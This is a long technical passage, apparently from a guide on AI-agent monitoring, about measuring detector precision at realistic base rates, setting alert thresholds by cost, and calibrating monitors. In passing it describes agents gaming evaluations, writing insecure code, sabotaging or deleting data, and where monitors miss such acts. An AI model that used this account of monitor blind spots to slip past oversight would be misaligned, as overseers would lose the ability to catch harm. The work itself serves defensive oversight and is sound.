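Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that included both harmless and harmful runs, 16% to 86% of the runs were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. Their own logistic regression performs reasonably well when attacks are this common. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and harmless runs, four of every five alerts are true.

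A balanced test set can also rank detectors in a misleading order. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 paired ethical and unethical action sequences, and the monitor sees only the steps before anything openly unethical happens. The main score is F1, which is high only if precision and sensitivity are both high. Gemma3-27B scored 0.839 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. But at a base rate of 8%, only 34.9% of Gemma's alerts were correct, compared with 100% of GPT-5.4's. That implies Gemma flagged about 14% of the ethical sequences. On balanced data, it made up for these false alarms by missing fewer of the unethical sequences (13.9% against 30.8%).

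*PreAct-Bench* uses an estimate of the share of user requests that are malicious, 8%, as the rate of misbehaviour by models, because no better figure was available. The true rate could be far lower, which would make Gemma's precision far lower too.

Even a precision of 100% in a test doesn't show that most alerts will be correct when the problem is rare. One of Abbasi's detectors, which weighted the words in each run, flagged none of 825 harmless runs, but its actual false positive rate could still be up to about 0.4%. At that rate, the imagined traffic would produce 4,000 false alarms a day, and precision would be below 2%.

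AUROC has a different weakness. It compares one problematic trace with one harmless trace at a time, so it doesn't reflect how many harmless traces there are. An AUROC of 0.879 means that, on average, a problematic trace scores below 12.1% of the harmless ones. That is about 100 runs in a test set with 825 harmless runs, but about 121,000 traces in the imagined traffic.

Detectors with the same excellent AUROC can differ widely in precision. For example, two detectors could each have an AUROC of 0.999 on the day's 1,000,000 traces, 100 of which are problematic. The first ranks 99 of the problematic traces above every harmless one and the last below 100,000 harmless ones, so it can catch 99 problems with no false alarms. The second ranks 1,000 harmless traces above all the problematic ones and all other harmless traces below them. It raises 1,000 false alarms before it catches any problem,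 and its precision is 9% when it has caught all 100.

Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting average precision at a stated base rate as well:

AP(π) = Σ (Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ(π)

The sum runs over all thresholds from the strictest to the loosest. Sₖ is the sensitivity at threshold k, and precisionₖ(π) is the precision at that threshold if the base rate is π. Each problematic trace contributes the precision at the threshold where the detector first catches it. The logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.879 has an average precision of 0.52 at a base rate of 10%, 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%. A detector that scores runs at random has an average precision roughly equal to the base rate. Average precision includes thresholds that an operator might never use, so they also recommend giving the precision at one fixed threshold.

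### Which harmless traces the monitor reads

The false positive rate also depends on how much of the harmless traffic resembles attacks. The hijacked-agent study included "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. The logistic regression flagged 38.7% of these, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs. At a base rate of 2%, its precision is 11.7% if all the harmless runs are ordinary and 3.9% if all of them are hard negatives. The 7.6% figure is for a mixture in which 27% of the harmless runs are hard negatives.

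The mixture of ordinary and hard traffic can change this detector's precision by a factor of about three at most, whereas lowering the base rate from 2% to 0.01% reduces it by a factor of almost 200. Abbasi and colleagues therefore overstate the case for very rare problems when they say that the mixture matters as much as the base rate. Their claim is fair for the range they studied, since going from ordinary to hard traffic lowers precision as much as a fall in the base rate from 2% to 0.6%.

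Still, a change in the mix of traffic can add many false alarms even when agents behave no worse than usual. Suppose the imagined monitor flags 0.5% of ordinary harmless traces and 10.5% of harmless security work. If security work makes up 5% of harmless traffic, the overall false positive rate is 1%. If a new customer doubles that share to 10%, the rate rises to 1.5%, which adds 5,000 false alarms a day.

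Unfamiliar tools can cause even more false alerts. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the sequence model, its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At a 2% base rate, its precision would have fallen from 23.8% to at most 2.7%, even if it had caught every attack. Randomly hiding tool names during training kept the false positive rate between 5% and 7%.

Results varied similarly for AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. Run with Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of the harmless runs in one collection, recorded from real models, and 31.3% in another, written by a language model. At a 2% base rate, these results imply a precision of 32% on the first collection and 5.4% on the second. The 32% is uncertain, with an interval from 20% to 59%, because the first collection had only 392 harmless runs.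 Precision calculated from someone else's test set is therefore a poor forecast of precision elsewhere, even when it is calculated for the right base rate.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Operators seldom know the base rate these calculations need, but they hardly need it to choose between detectors, because the detector with the higher S/F has the higher precision at any base rate. When Kim and colleagues varied the base rate of false references from 0.5% to 30%, the precision of Opus 4.7 rose from 2.9% to 71.6%, but the order of the four models they compared never changed.

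To predict the number of false alarms per true alert, however, an operator has to estimate the base rate. The monitor's own alerts offer one way. If A is the share of all traces that raise an alert, then

A = πS + (1 − π)F

and solving for π gives

π = (A − F) / (S − F)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The imagined monitor raises 10,089 alerts in 1,000,000 traces, so A is 1.0089%. Subtracting the false positive rate of 1% and dividing by 0.89 gives the correct answer of 0.01%.

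In practice, this method would fail here because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the operator believes that F is 1% when it is really 1.05%. The monitor then raises about 10,589 alerts a day, and the formula gives 662 problematic traces instead of 100. If F is really 0.95%, the formula gives minus 462. To estimate the base rate to within 50%, the operator would have to know F to within 0.0045 percentage points, which would take about 19 million labelled harmless traces. The extra security work in the earlier example would make the estimate 57 times too high.

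Chance also makes the number of false alarms vary by about 100 from day to day, which is more than the 90 true alerts the operator is trying to detect in the total. Averaging over several months removes most of this variation but doesn't correct a wrong value of F. The estimator works well when problems are common. At a base rate of 10%, using 1% for F when it is really 1.05% raises the estimate only from 10% to 10.05%.

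For rare problems it is better to have people read a random sample of alerts. Suppose they read 1,000 and find 9 true ones. Precision is then about 0.9%, and the base rate follows from

π = A × precision / S

which again gives 100 problematic traces a day. With only nine true alerts in the sample, the plausible range runs from about 45 to 190. This method doesn't need F, but it does need S, and S comes from a test set. If real problems are subtler than the test cases and the monitor catches only 45% of them, the true number is twice the estimate. Reading traces without alerts would reveal this in principle, but they contain about one problem in 99,000.

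Published incident counts may not give the base rate, because they often measure something else. Auditors found false references in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. A paper has many references, most of them presumably genuine, so the rate per reference must be well below 1.1%, as Kim and colleagues point out. An assumed rate of 2% therefore looks too high, and the precision figures based on it are probably too high as well.

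### What a weak alert is worth

An alert that is true 0.9% of the time is still informative. A trace chosen at random has a 0.01% chance of being problematic, and an alert raises this about 90-fold. Reviewers who read every trace with an alert would read 1% of the traffic and find 90% of the problems, while a random 1% of the traffic would contain about 1% of them.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Whether finding one real problem justifies 112 readings depends on how much work the readings take and how much harm a missed problem would do, which the next chapter covers.

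A second check can make the alerts much more precise. Suppose another detector reads the 10,089 flagged traces, and it also catches 90% of problems and flags 1% of harmless traces. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it flags 81 of the 90 true alerts and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, but the monitor misses 19 problems a day instead of 10. A third independent check with the same error rates would leave 73 true alerts and one false alarm.

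Independence is the weak point. The second detector reads only those harmless traces that have already fooled the first, and they are likely to be hard negatives for both. If its false positive rate on them is 3.3% instead of 1%, about the same increase as for Abbasi's logistic regression, the final precision is 20%. If the two detectors react to the same features and the rate is 30%, it is 2.6%. A developer should therefore measure the second detector's false positive rate on the first one's false alarms, not on ordinary traffic. (Repeated alarms from one detector within a single task are even less likely to be independent.)

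Kim and colleagues measured something similar with three databases of scientific papers. They looked up each reference in all of them and compared three rules:

| Flag the reference if | False references flagged | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| At least two lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

At a base rate of 2%, requiring all three to agree raises precision from 2.3% to 9.5%. It also removes most of the sensitivity, because many false references cite a real paper with the wrong details, and a search by title finds that paper.

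The table also shows that the databases are not quite independent. On average, each lacks 33% of the genuine references. If their gaps were independent, at most 3.5% of genuine references would be missing from all three, but 4.9% are. The difference is larger for false references, with 25% missing from all three compared with at most 13% if the gaps were independent. The overlap among false references is useful, since an invented title should be missing from every database. The combined rule has a higher S/F than it would with three independent databases that had the same average rates, but it still produces more than nine false alarms for every true alert.

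## Where should the alert threshold be set?

Reviewers of the hypothetical monitor's alerts read about 112 alerts for each real problem they find. The effort is worthwhile if missing that problem would do more harm than 111 needless readings. To choose a threshold, a developer therefore needs to estimate the harm from a missed problem and from a false alarm, because the scores alone aren't enough.

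### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a trace is problematic, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. An alert then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

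p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule in a more general form. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the unit can be money, time or anything else. The threshold can be far below 50%. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

Each action needs its own threshold. For example, a trace that all three simple detectors flag has a 0.48% probability of being problematic, as calculated earlier. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a needless review and 1,000 to a miss. The threshold for review is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so a reviewer should read the trace. Ignoring it has an expected loss of 4.8, compared with about 1 for reading it. If the monitor could also block the agent, and a wrongful block had a loss of 50, the threshold for blocking would be 50/1,050, or about 4.8%,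 so the monitor should not block the agent.

The 4.8% threshold for blocking applies when the alternative is doing nothing. If the alternative is a prompt review that would prevent 90% of the harm, blocking prevents only the remaining 100 units, so the threshold rises to about 33%.

Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. The cost table of a well-known dataset on bank loans charged 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted, although a refused loan leaves the bank with the same cash either way. A similar mistake is easy to make with a monitor, because a review takes time whether or not the trace is problematic. The general formula avoids it by including all four outcomes:

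threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP)

C_TN is the cost of correctly not alerting, and C_TP is the cost of a true alert, including any harm that the alert fails to prevent. If a review costs 1 and prevents all the harm, the threshold is still 0.1%. If the review prevents only half the harm, a true alert costs 501 and the threshold doubles to 0.2%. So the cost of a miss should include only the harm that an alert would have prevented.

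The cost of a miss also varies between traces. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. Likewise, an agent with access to a company's payment system can do more damage than one confined to a test environment. If a miss costs 5,000 for the first agent and 20 for the second, their review thresholds are 0.02% and 4.8%. A reviewer should read a trace scored 0.48% if it comes from the first agent but not if it comes from the second.

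### The same rule on the ROC curve

The cost rule needs probabilities, but a developer can apply the same idea to any score by looking at the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, give the slope of the curve at the best threshold. In terms of the base rate π and the two costs, it is

slope = (1 − π)/π × C_FP/C_FN

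For reviews in the imagined traffic, the slope is 9,999 × 1/1,000, or about 10. The developer should keep lowering the threshold as long as each additional percentage point in the false positive rate adds at least ten percentage points of sensitivity. For blocks, the slope is about 500.

The slope of the ROC curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio of the traces that score exactly at that threshold. Three of the eight combinations of flags from the three simple detectors have a likelihood ratio above 10, so reviewers should read all traces with those combinations, about 12,000 a day. No combination comes close to the ratio of 500 needed for a block, so these detectors never justify one on their own.

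The next table shows what the first chapter's four thresholds would produce in the imagined traffic if their error rates stayed the same as on the test set. The weighted total counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 1,000.

| Threshold | Problems caught (of 100) | False alarms a day | Youden's J | F1 on the balanced test set | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
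| 0.8 | 40 | 9,999 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 69,999 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 49,995 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 79,995 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 159,984 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 169,984 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 399,960 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 401,960 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives the lowest expected loss. Lowering it to 0.6 raises sensitivity by 30 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4, a gain of only 7.5 points of sensitivity for each added point of false positives.

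### Accuracy, Youden's J and F1

Developers often choose the threshold that maximises a summary score. The three most common scores all contain hidden assumptions about how bad a missed problem is compared with a false alarm, and these assumptions can be badly wrong when problems are rare.

Accuracy gives a missed problem and a false alarm the same weight. This is why a program that never raises an alert scored so well on accuracy in the last chapter.

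Youden's J is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. It is highest at a threshold of 0.4, where the monitor is worse than having no monitor. J gives 1% of the problematic traces the same weight as 1% of the harmless ones, which in the imagined traffic means one trace and 9,999 traces respectively. Maximising J therefore assumes that a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point in terms of probability, saying that maximising J implicitly sets the threshold at the base rate. Some operators may consider a miss that bad, but they should decide that themselves.

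Rousson and Zumbrunn show that the choice of threshold can matter a lot even when the outcome is common. They predicted deaths from heart disease among 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it within 30 years. Maximising J gave a threshold of 30.6%. Using that threshold was worse than treating nobody or treating everybody for a doctor whose own weighing of missed cases against unnecessary treatment implied a threshold only moderately higher or lower.

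F1 combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true alerts, false alarms and misses. On the balanced test set, F1 is also highest at 0.4. If the developer recalculates it for the real base rate, it is highest at 0.8, which is the threshold with the lowest cost in the table. This match is a coincidence, because the F1 formula doesn't include costs. If a miss cost 10,000, the threshold with the lowest cost would be 0.4, and if it cost 100, raising no alerts would cost least. F1 would still be highest at 0.8 in both cases.

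In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that, if the scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. To maximise F1, a monitor whose best F1 is 0.2 should alert at 10%, as if a miss were as bad as nine false alarms. If better detectors raise its best F1 to 0.8, the threshold rises to 40%, which implies that a miss is only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, even though the harm has not changed.

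The F1 threshold also depends on the other traces in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 10% should be flagged if every other case in the batch is less probable, but not if it is among many cases with a probability of 50%, where the threshold is about a third. If a classifier gives every case the same score, flagging everything gives the best F1. In the imagined traffic, a broken detector tuned this way would raise 1,000,000 alerts a day.

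### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure that does include the costs, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It is called net benefit:

net benefit = πS − (1 − π)F × t/(1 − t)

S is the sensitivity, F is the false positive rate, and t is the probability at which the operator would act. By the cost rule, t/(1 − t) equals C_FP/C_FN, so the formula weights false alarms by how bad the operator considers one to be relative to a missed problem, then subtracts them from true alerts.

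If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the monitor at a threshold of 0.8 has a net benefit of 40 − 9,999/1,000, or about 30 per million traces. This is equivalent to catching 30 problems in those traces with no false alarms. The net benefit is 20 at a threshold of 0.6 and −70 at 0.4. Raising no alerts has a net benefit of zero, so using a monitor with a negative net benefit is worse than raising no alerts.

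Van Calster and colleagues calculated the net benefit of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. With a 10% threshold, the model correctly selected 414 of 894 women for advanced surgery and wrongly selected 164. At this threshold, nine needless operations offset the benefit of one correct one, so the net benefit is (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.44. This is equivalent to 44 correct operations and no needless ones per 100 women.

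In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) argue that nobody can use a predicted risk to make a decision without judging how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. In response to the objection that nobody knows this ratio, they suggest asking doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one dangerous cancer. A doctor who answers ten has a threshold of 10% and treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy.

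People will give different answers, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of them. For the tumour model, doctors from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, and using the model was better than operating on everyone or no one across that whole range. A range can be enough for a monitor too:

| Number of false alarms that one miss is worth | Best choice for the imagined traffic |
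|---|---|
| Below 250 | No alerts |
| 250 to 1,333 | Threshold of 0.8 |
| 1,333 to 5,500 | Threshold of 0.6 |
| 5,500 to 30,000 | Threshold of 0.4 |
| 30,000 to 300,000 | Threshold of 0.2 |
| Above 300,000 | An alert on every trace |

An operator who is sure only that a miss is worth somewhere between 300 and 1,200 reviews already has enough information to choose 0.8.

All of this assumes that the error rates and probabilities are right. In the tumour study, the cost rule gave a threshold of 10%, but 6% would have given the lowest total cost on the actual patients. There were 23% more cancers than the model predicted, so a predicted risk of 6% probably meant a higher actual risk.

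### Two rules that need no costs

If the operator won't give even a range for how bad each kind of error is, they can cap the rate of one kind and minimise the other. *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for rare classes, calls this the Neyman-Pearson paradigm. For example, the operator might allow a false positive rate of 0.1% and choose the threshold with the highest sensitivity within that limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) points out that the labels can be swapped, so an operator who worries more about misses can cap the miss rate instead.

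A cap on one type of error is easy to explain and audit, but errors of the other type can be numerous. Requiring the monitor in the table to catch 90% of problems would mean accepting 160,000 false alarms a day. Van Calster and colleagues criticise such requirements in medicine for this reason. The threshold set by a 90% sensitivity requirement depends on the specificity and the base rate, and may not reflect how anyone weighs missed problems against false alarms. A 0.1% cap on false positives has a similar weakness, since it allows 1,000 false alarms a day in the imagined traffic and 10,000 if the traffic grows tenfold.

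According to *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a threshold that exactly meets the cap on a sample has a considerable chance of exceeding it on the whole population, so the developer needs a safety margin.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) describes a way to cap both error rates at once by letting the classifier decline to decide. A monitor could pass the undecided traces to a detector that needs more compute, as in the two-threshold cascade described earlier. The error rates then cover only the traces the monitor decided, so they can look excellent just because it decided very few. The operator therefore also needs to know how many traces it left undecided.

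The other option is to start from the number of traces that people can read. Suppose the reviewers can read 500 a day. The monitor sends them the 500 highest-scoring traces, and the threshold is whatever score the 500th trace has. If the monitor catches 60% of the problems at that point, the day looks like this:

| | Problematic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| No alert | 40 | 999,460 | 999,500 |

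Of the 500 traces read, 60 are problematic, so precision is 12%, and 40 other problematic traces go unread. The 60% recall is an assumption, and it is demanding because the false positive rate is only 0.044%.

The capacity rule needs no labels, costs or base rate, and it keeps the workload within what the staff can handle. But the monitor raises 500 alerts even on a day with no problems. If a faulty update produces 2,000 problematic traces in one day, reviewers can find at most a quarter of them, and the alert count is the same as on any other day. The rule also can't rank a day's traces until the day is over, which is too late to block anything. In practice an operator would set the threshold from recent traffic and accept that the number of alerts will vary.

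A fixed review capacity also reflects a judgment about how much reading is worthwhile to catch a problem, because somebody chose how many reviewers to hire. The company can check that choice by occasionally having people read the next 500 traces down the ranking. Suppose avoiding a miss is worth 1,000 readings. If reviewers find ten problems in the batch, that is 50 readings per problem, and the company should hire more reviewers. If they find only one problem in ten such batches, that is 5,000 readings per problem, and the existing capacity is enough. The average for the first 500 traces, about eight readings per problem, can't be used for this check because it includes the easy cases at the top of the ranking.

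### How LLM judges trade misses for false alarms

Many LLM judges return only yes or no, so the developer has no score on which to set a threshold. The balance between missed problems and false alarms then depends on which model and prompt the developer uses. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this balance for 22 language models on 3,010 samples, half showing misbehaviour and half harmless versions of the same tasks. The misbehaviour included insecure code, answers that followed a misleading hint, and tricks to satisfy an evaluation without doing the work.

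Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a moderate correlation of −0.54 between miss rate and false alarm rate. The correlation is across different models, so it doesn't measure the tradeoff along a single monitor's ROC curve. Some models were worse than others on both rates, and replacing one of these with a model that does better on both reduces misses and false alarms together.

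Yang and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked only for a verdict with one that asked the judge to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it found. They give detailed results for four models:

| Judge | Missed, verdict only | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
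| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

Asking the judges to quote evidence reduced misses for all four but sharply increased false alarms for three. This is surprising, because the same prompt told them to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient. Yang and colleagues suspect that having to quote evidence encourages judges to read too much into suspicious-looking passages. However, the prompt also asked for categories and severities, and told judges to look for anything that could reduce safety. Any of these changes could have caused the shift.

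The paper concludes that prompts mainly trade a judge's missed problems against its false alarms without making it more reliable. That fits Gemini but not Qwen3-14B, which improved on both errors. It doesn't quite fit GPT-4o-mini either. When the prompt gave that model a few labelled examples, it missed 18% and falsely flagged 48%, both lower than when the prompt asked for evidence. Prompts can evidently make a judge more reliable as well as change how readily it flags.

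In the imagined traffic, the evidence prompt would help Gemini catch eight more problems a day but add about 220,000 false alarms, or 27,500 for each extra catch, which few operators would accept. The false alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, where most harmless traces don't come from tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. The models tested are also fairly old and cheap. But even a tenth of Gemini's false alarm rate with the shorter prompt would produce 36,000 false alarms a day.

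Fine-tuning had larger effects, but only on some kinds of misbehaviour. Training a small Qwen model on insecure code cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. The same training raised its miss rate to 86% on coding tasks where a model games the evaluation. A single pair of error rates for all misbehaviour would hide this difference, and so would a single threshold based on that pair.

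### Which mistake is worse?

The reason to favour sensitivity is that some harm can't be undone. A company can't take back a leaked password or restore data that an agent deleted along with its backups, whereas a false alarm may take a few minutes to read. Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms, because someone has to discover the harm and trace it back to the agent. An operator who responds to complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms and tend to raise the threshold, even if it is already too high.

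One reason to favour specificity is that false alerts can harm the people whose work the monitor flags. They may lose access to an account or have to explain themselves to an employer. Even a review that leads to no action exposes a private conversation to a stranger. At 440 false alerts a day, this would happen about 160,000 times a year. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also become less careful, so a low threshold can catch fewer problems than its measured sensitivity implies. Some interventions are also dangerous in themselves, as Guerin and colleagues note for autonomous machines. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if the move had never started.

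An operator can resolve part of this disagreement by setting different thresholds for different actions. The threshold for review can be low, because the risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to read more traces. Anything that affects the user, such as blocking or reporting them, can have a high threshold, because doing so on weak evidence would be unfair.

Privacy is harder to settle this way, because the review itself causes the harm. If the loss of privacy raises the harm assigned to a needless review from 1 to 10, the review threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and reviewers should not read the trace scored 0.48%. The threshold should also depend on how much harm an alert can prevent. If an agent can send out a customer list within seconds, a review an hour later prevents little of the damage, and lowering the review threshold mostly adds false alarms. The operator would do better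 to improve the automatic block.

The base rate of problems can change which threshold is best, even when both sides agree on how many reviews it is worth doing to avoid a miss. Suppose avoiding one miss is worth 1,000 reviews. In the imagined traffic, where 0.01% of traces are problematic, the best of the four thresholds is 0.8, which catches 40% of problems. If 1% of traces were problematic, the best would be 0.2, which catches 98%. An operator who expects misbehaviour to rise suddenly, for instance after releasing a new model, therefore has a reason to lower the threshold for a while.

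False alarms mostly harm users and reviewers, while a missed act of sabotage may harm people who never used the system. Setting the threshold therefore requires deciding how much weight to give the harm to each group, and facts alone can't determine that.

If preventing one miss is worth more than 300,000 reviews, the best choice in the table is to alert on every trace, but no staff could read 1,000,000 traces a day. An operator who believes a miss would be that disastrous should restrict what the agent can do, or not deploy it, because no threshold would make this monitor adequate.

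## How is a threshold calibrated, and how can one tell that it holds?

The cost rule sends a trace to a reviewer when its probability of being problematic is above, say, 0.1%. This works only if the monitor's probabilities are accurate. A cap on false alarms works only if the threshold produces the intended false positive rate on live traffic. Developers call meeting either condition "calibration", but the two tasks require different data. Turning scores into probabilities requires labelled examples of both problematic and harmless traces. Setting a threshold with a known false positive rate requires only harmless traces, and it works for any score, even one that can't be read as a probability.

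### Turning scores into probabilities

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency. For example, 20% of the traces scored 0.2 should be problematic. To check this, a developer can draw a reliability diagram, also called a calibration curve. They group labelled traces by score and plot each group's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of problematic traces on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If 200 traces score about 0.85 and only 120 of them are problematic, their point is at 60%, well below the diagonal.

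*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) calls a model overconfident if its probabilities are too far from 50% and underconfident if they are too close to 50%. A model can also lean towards one class, with probabilities that are too high or too low throughout. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) includes reliability diagrams for nine guard models, six of which tended to be overconfident, including three versions of Llama Guard.

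Platt scaling corrects such errors by fitting an S-shaped curve to labelled examples:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B))

This is the straight line ℓ = As + B from the chapter on combining scores, converted to a probability. With A = 6 and B = −5, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.60 and a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.12. The method fits only two numbers, so it needs little data, but it can only fix errors that have this shape.

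Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of a problem. Suppose four equally large groups of traces, from the lowest scores to the highest, are 2%, 10%, 6% and 30% problematic. The two middle groups are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and returns 2%, 8%, 8% and 30%. It can fit any rising curve, but with few examples it also fits the noise. For example, it may return 100% for the highest scores just because the three traces with those scores were all problematic.

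Both methods preserve the order of the traces, except for the ties that isotonic regression creates. Developers should fit them on traces not used to train the detectors or the combiner.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on five public datasets, using classifiers built from decision trees. The paper measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted and observed shares, weighted by the size of each group. The error was 5.2 percentage points on the original data. It rose to 6.1 points when the training data were balanced by adding synthetic positives, and to 18.6 when they were balanced by removing negatives. Platt scaling cut the 6.1-point error to 2.1 points, and isotonic regression cut it to 2.5.

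This error measure is nearly useless for rare problems, because a program that gives every trace in the imagined traffic a score of 0 has an error of only 0.01 points. Reliability diagrams with ten equal-width groups also fail, because nearly every trace falls in the group from 0 to 10%, which contains both the 0.1% threshold for review and the 4.8% threshold for blocking from the last chapter. The developer needs much narrower groups within that range, and many labels for each. If a score of 1% is right, reading 3,000 traces with that score would turn up about 30 problems, which would only narrow the true share to between about 0.7% and 1.4%.

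### Correcting for the real base rate

A combiner whose training data contains a larger share of problems than live traffic returns probabilities that are too high, as an earlier chapter showed. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that correcting them takes only an adjustment by Bayes' theorem, not a new model. If π₀ is the share of problematic traces in the training data and π is the real base rate, then

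corrected odds = raw odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Suppose a combiner is trained on equal numbers of problematic and harmless traces, but only 1 in 10,000 real traces is problematic. If the combiner gives a trace a 99% probability of being problematic, that is odds of 99 to 1. The odds of a problem were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 9,999 in reality, so the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999. That is a probability of 99/10,098, or about 1%.

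| Raw score | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 90.9% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.8% | 4.8% |
| 99.99% | 50% |

The raw-score thresholds are therefore about 91% for reviewing a trace and about 99.8% for blocking it. The correction magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. If the combiner returns 99.9% where 99% would be right, the corrected probability is 9% instead of 1%. A reliability diagram of the raw scores would barely show the difference.

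The correction also assumes that the share of each class has changed but the traces within each class still look the same, which *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability shift. If the problematic traces in the training set are blatant and the real ones are subtle, a raw score of 99% doesn't have the likelihood ratio that the formula assumes.

Synthetic examples can break this assumption too. Liu found that the correction repairs probabilities after a developer discards negatives, but not after the developer adds positives with SMOTE, a method that creates examples by interpolating between existing ones. SMOTE changes what the positives look like as well as how many there are. Platt scaling and isotonic regression repaired the probabilities after SMOTE, but both need real positives.

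Liu's explanation for one large calibration error is doubtful. On the most unbalanced dataset, with 34 positives among 2,417 examples, discarding negatives raised the error from 0.8 to 39.5 points. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set that remained, about 50 examples, because another sample of that size gave almost the same error. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of balancing from the effect of size. A model that gave every case a 40% probability when only 1.4% are positive would be off by almost 39 points, and the base-rate correction might remove most of that error.

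### Certifying a false positive rate

Setting a threshold so that 5% of a sample of harmless traces score above it doesn't reliably limit false positives to 5% on new traffic, because the sample's highest scores vary by chance. With 100 harmless traces, the developer would use the sixth-highest score as the threshold, which leaves five above it. The true false positive rate would then exceed 5% about 62% of the time.

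*Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) replaces this with a stricter choice from the same ranked list. The strictest version uses the highest of m harmless scores as the threshold and raises an alert only above it. Suppose exactly 5% of harmless traffic scores above t. The threshold is too low only if all m harmless scores fall below t, which happens with probability 0.95^m. With 59 traces this probability is 4.8%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%. With 58 traces it is 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

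In general, to certify a false positive rate of α with a risk δ of being wrong, the developer needs

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Certifying a false-alarm rate of α with 95% confidence takes roughly m = 3/α independent harmless traces. For a rate of 0.01%, or about 100 false alarms a day in the imagined traffic, that is about 30,000 traces.

Setting a threshold requires at least 30,000 traces. With only that many, the threshold must be the highest score, so the true rate averages 0.003%, a third of what the operator allows, and the monitor misses problems that a lower threshold could catch. With 300,000 traces, the developer could use the 21st-highest score, and the true rate would average 0.007%.

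A random sample of 30,000 traces will contain about three problematic ones, which the developer has to remove. If a problematic trace went unnoticed and had the highest score, that score would become the threshold. False alarms would stay low, but every problem with a lower score would be missed. Instead of reading all 30,000 traces, the developer can read down from the highest score, set aside the problematic ones, and stop at the harmless trace whose score will be the threshold.

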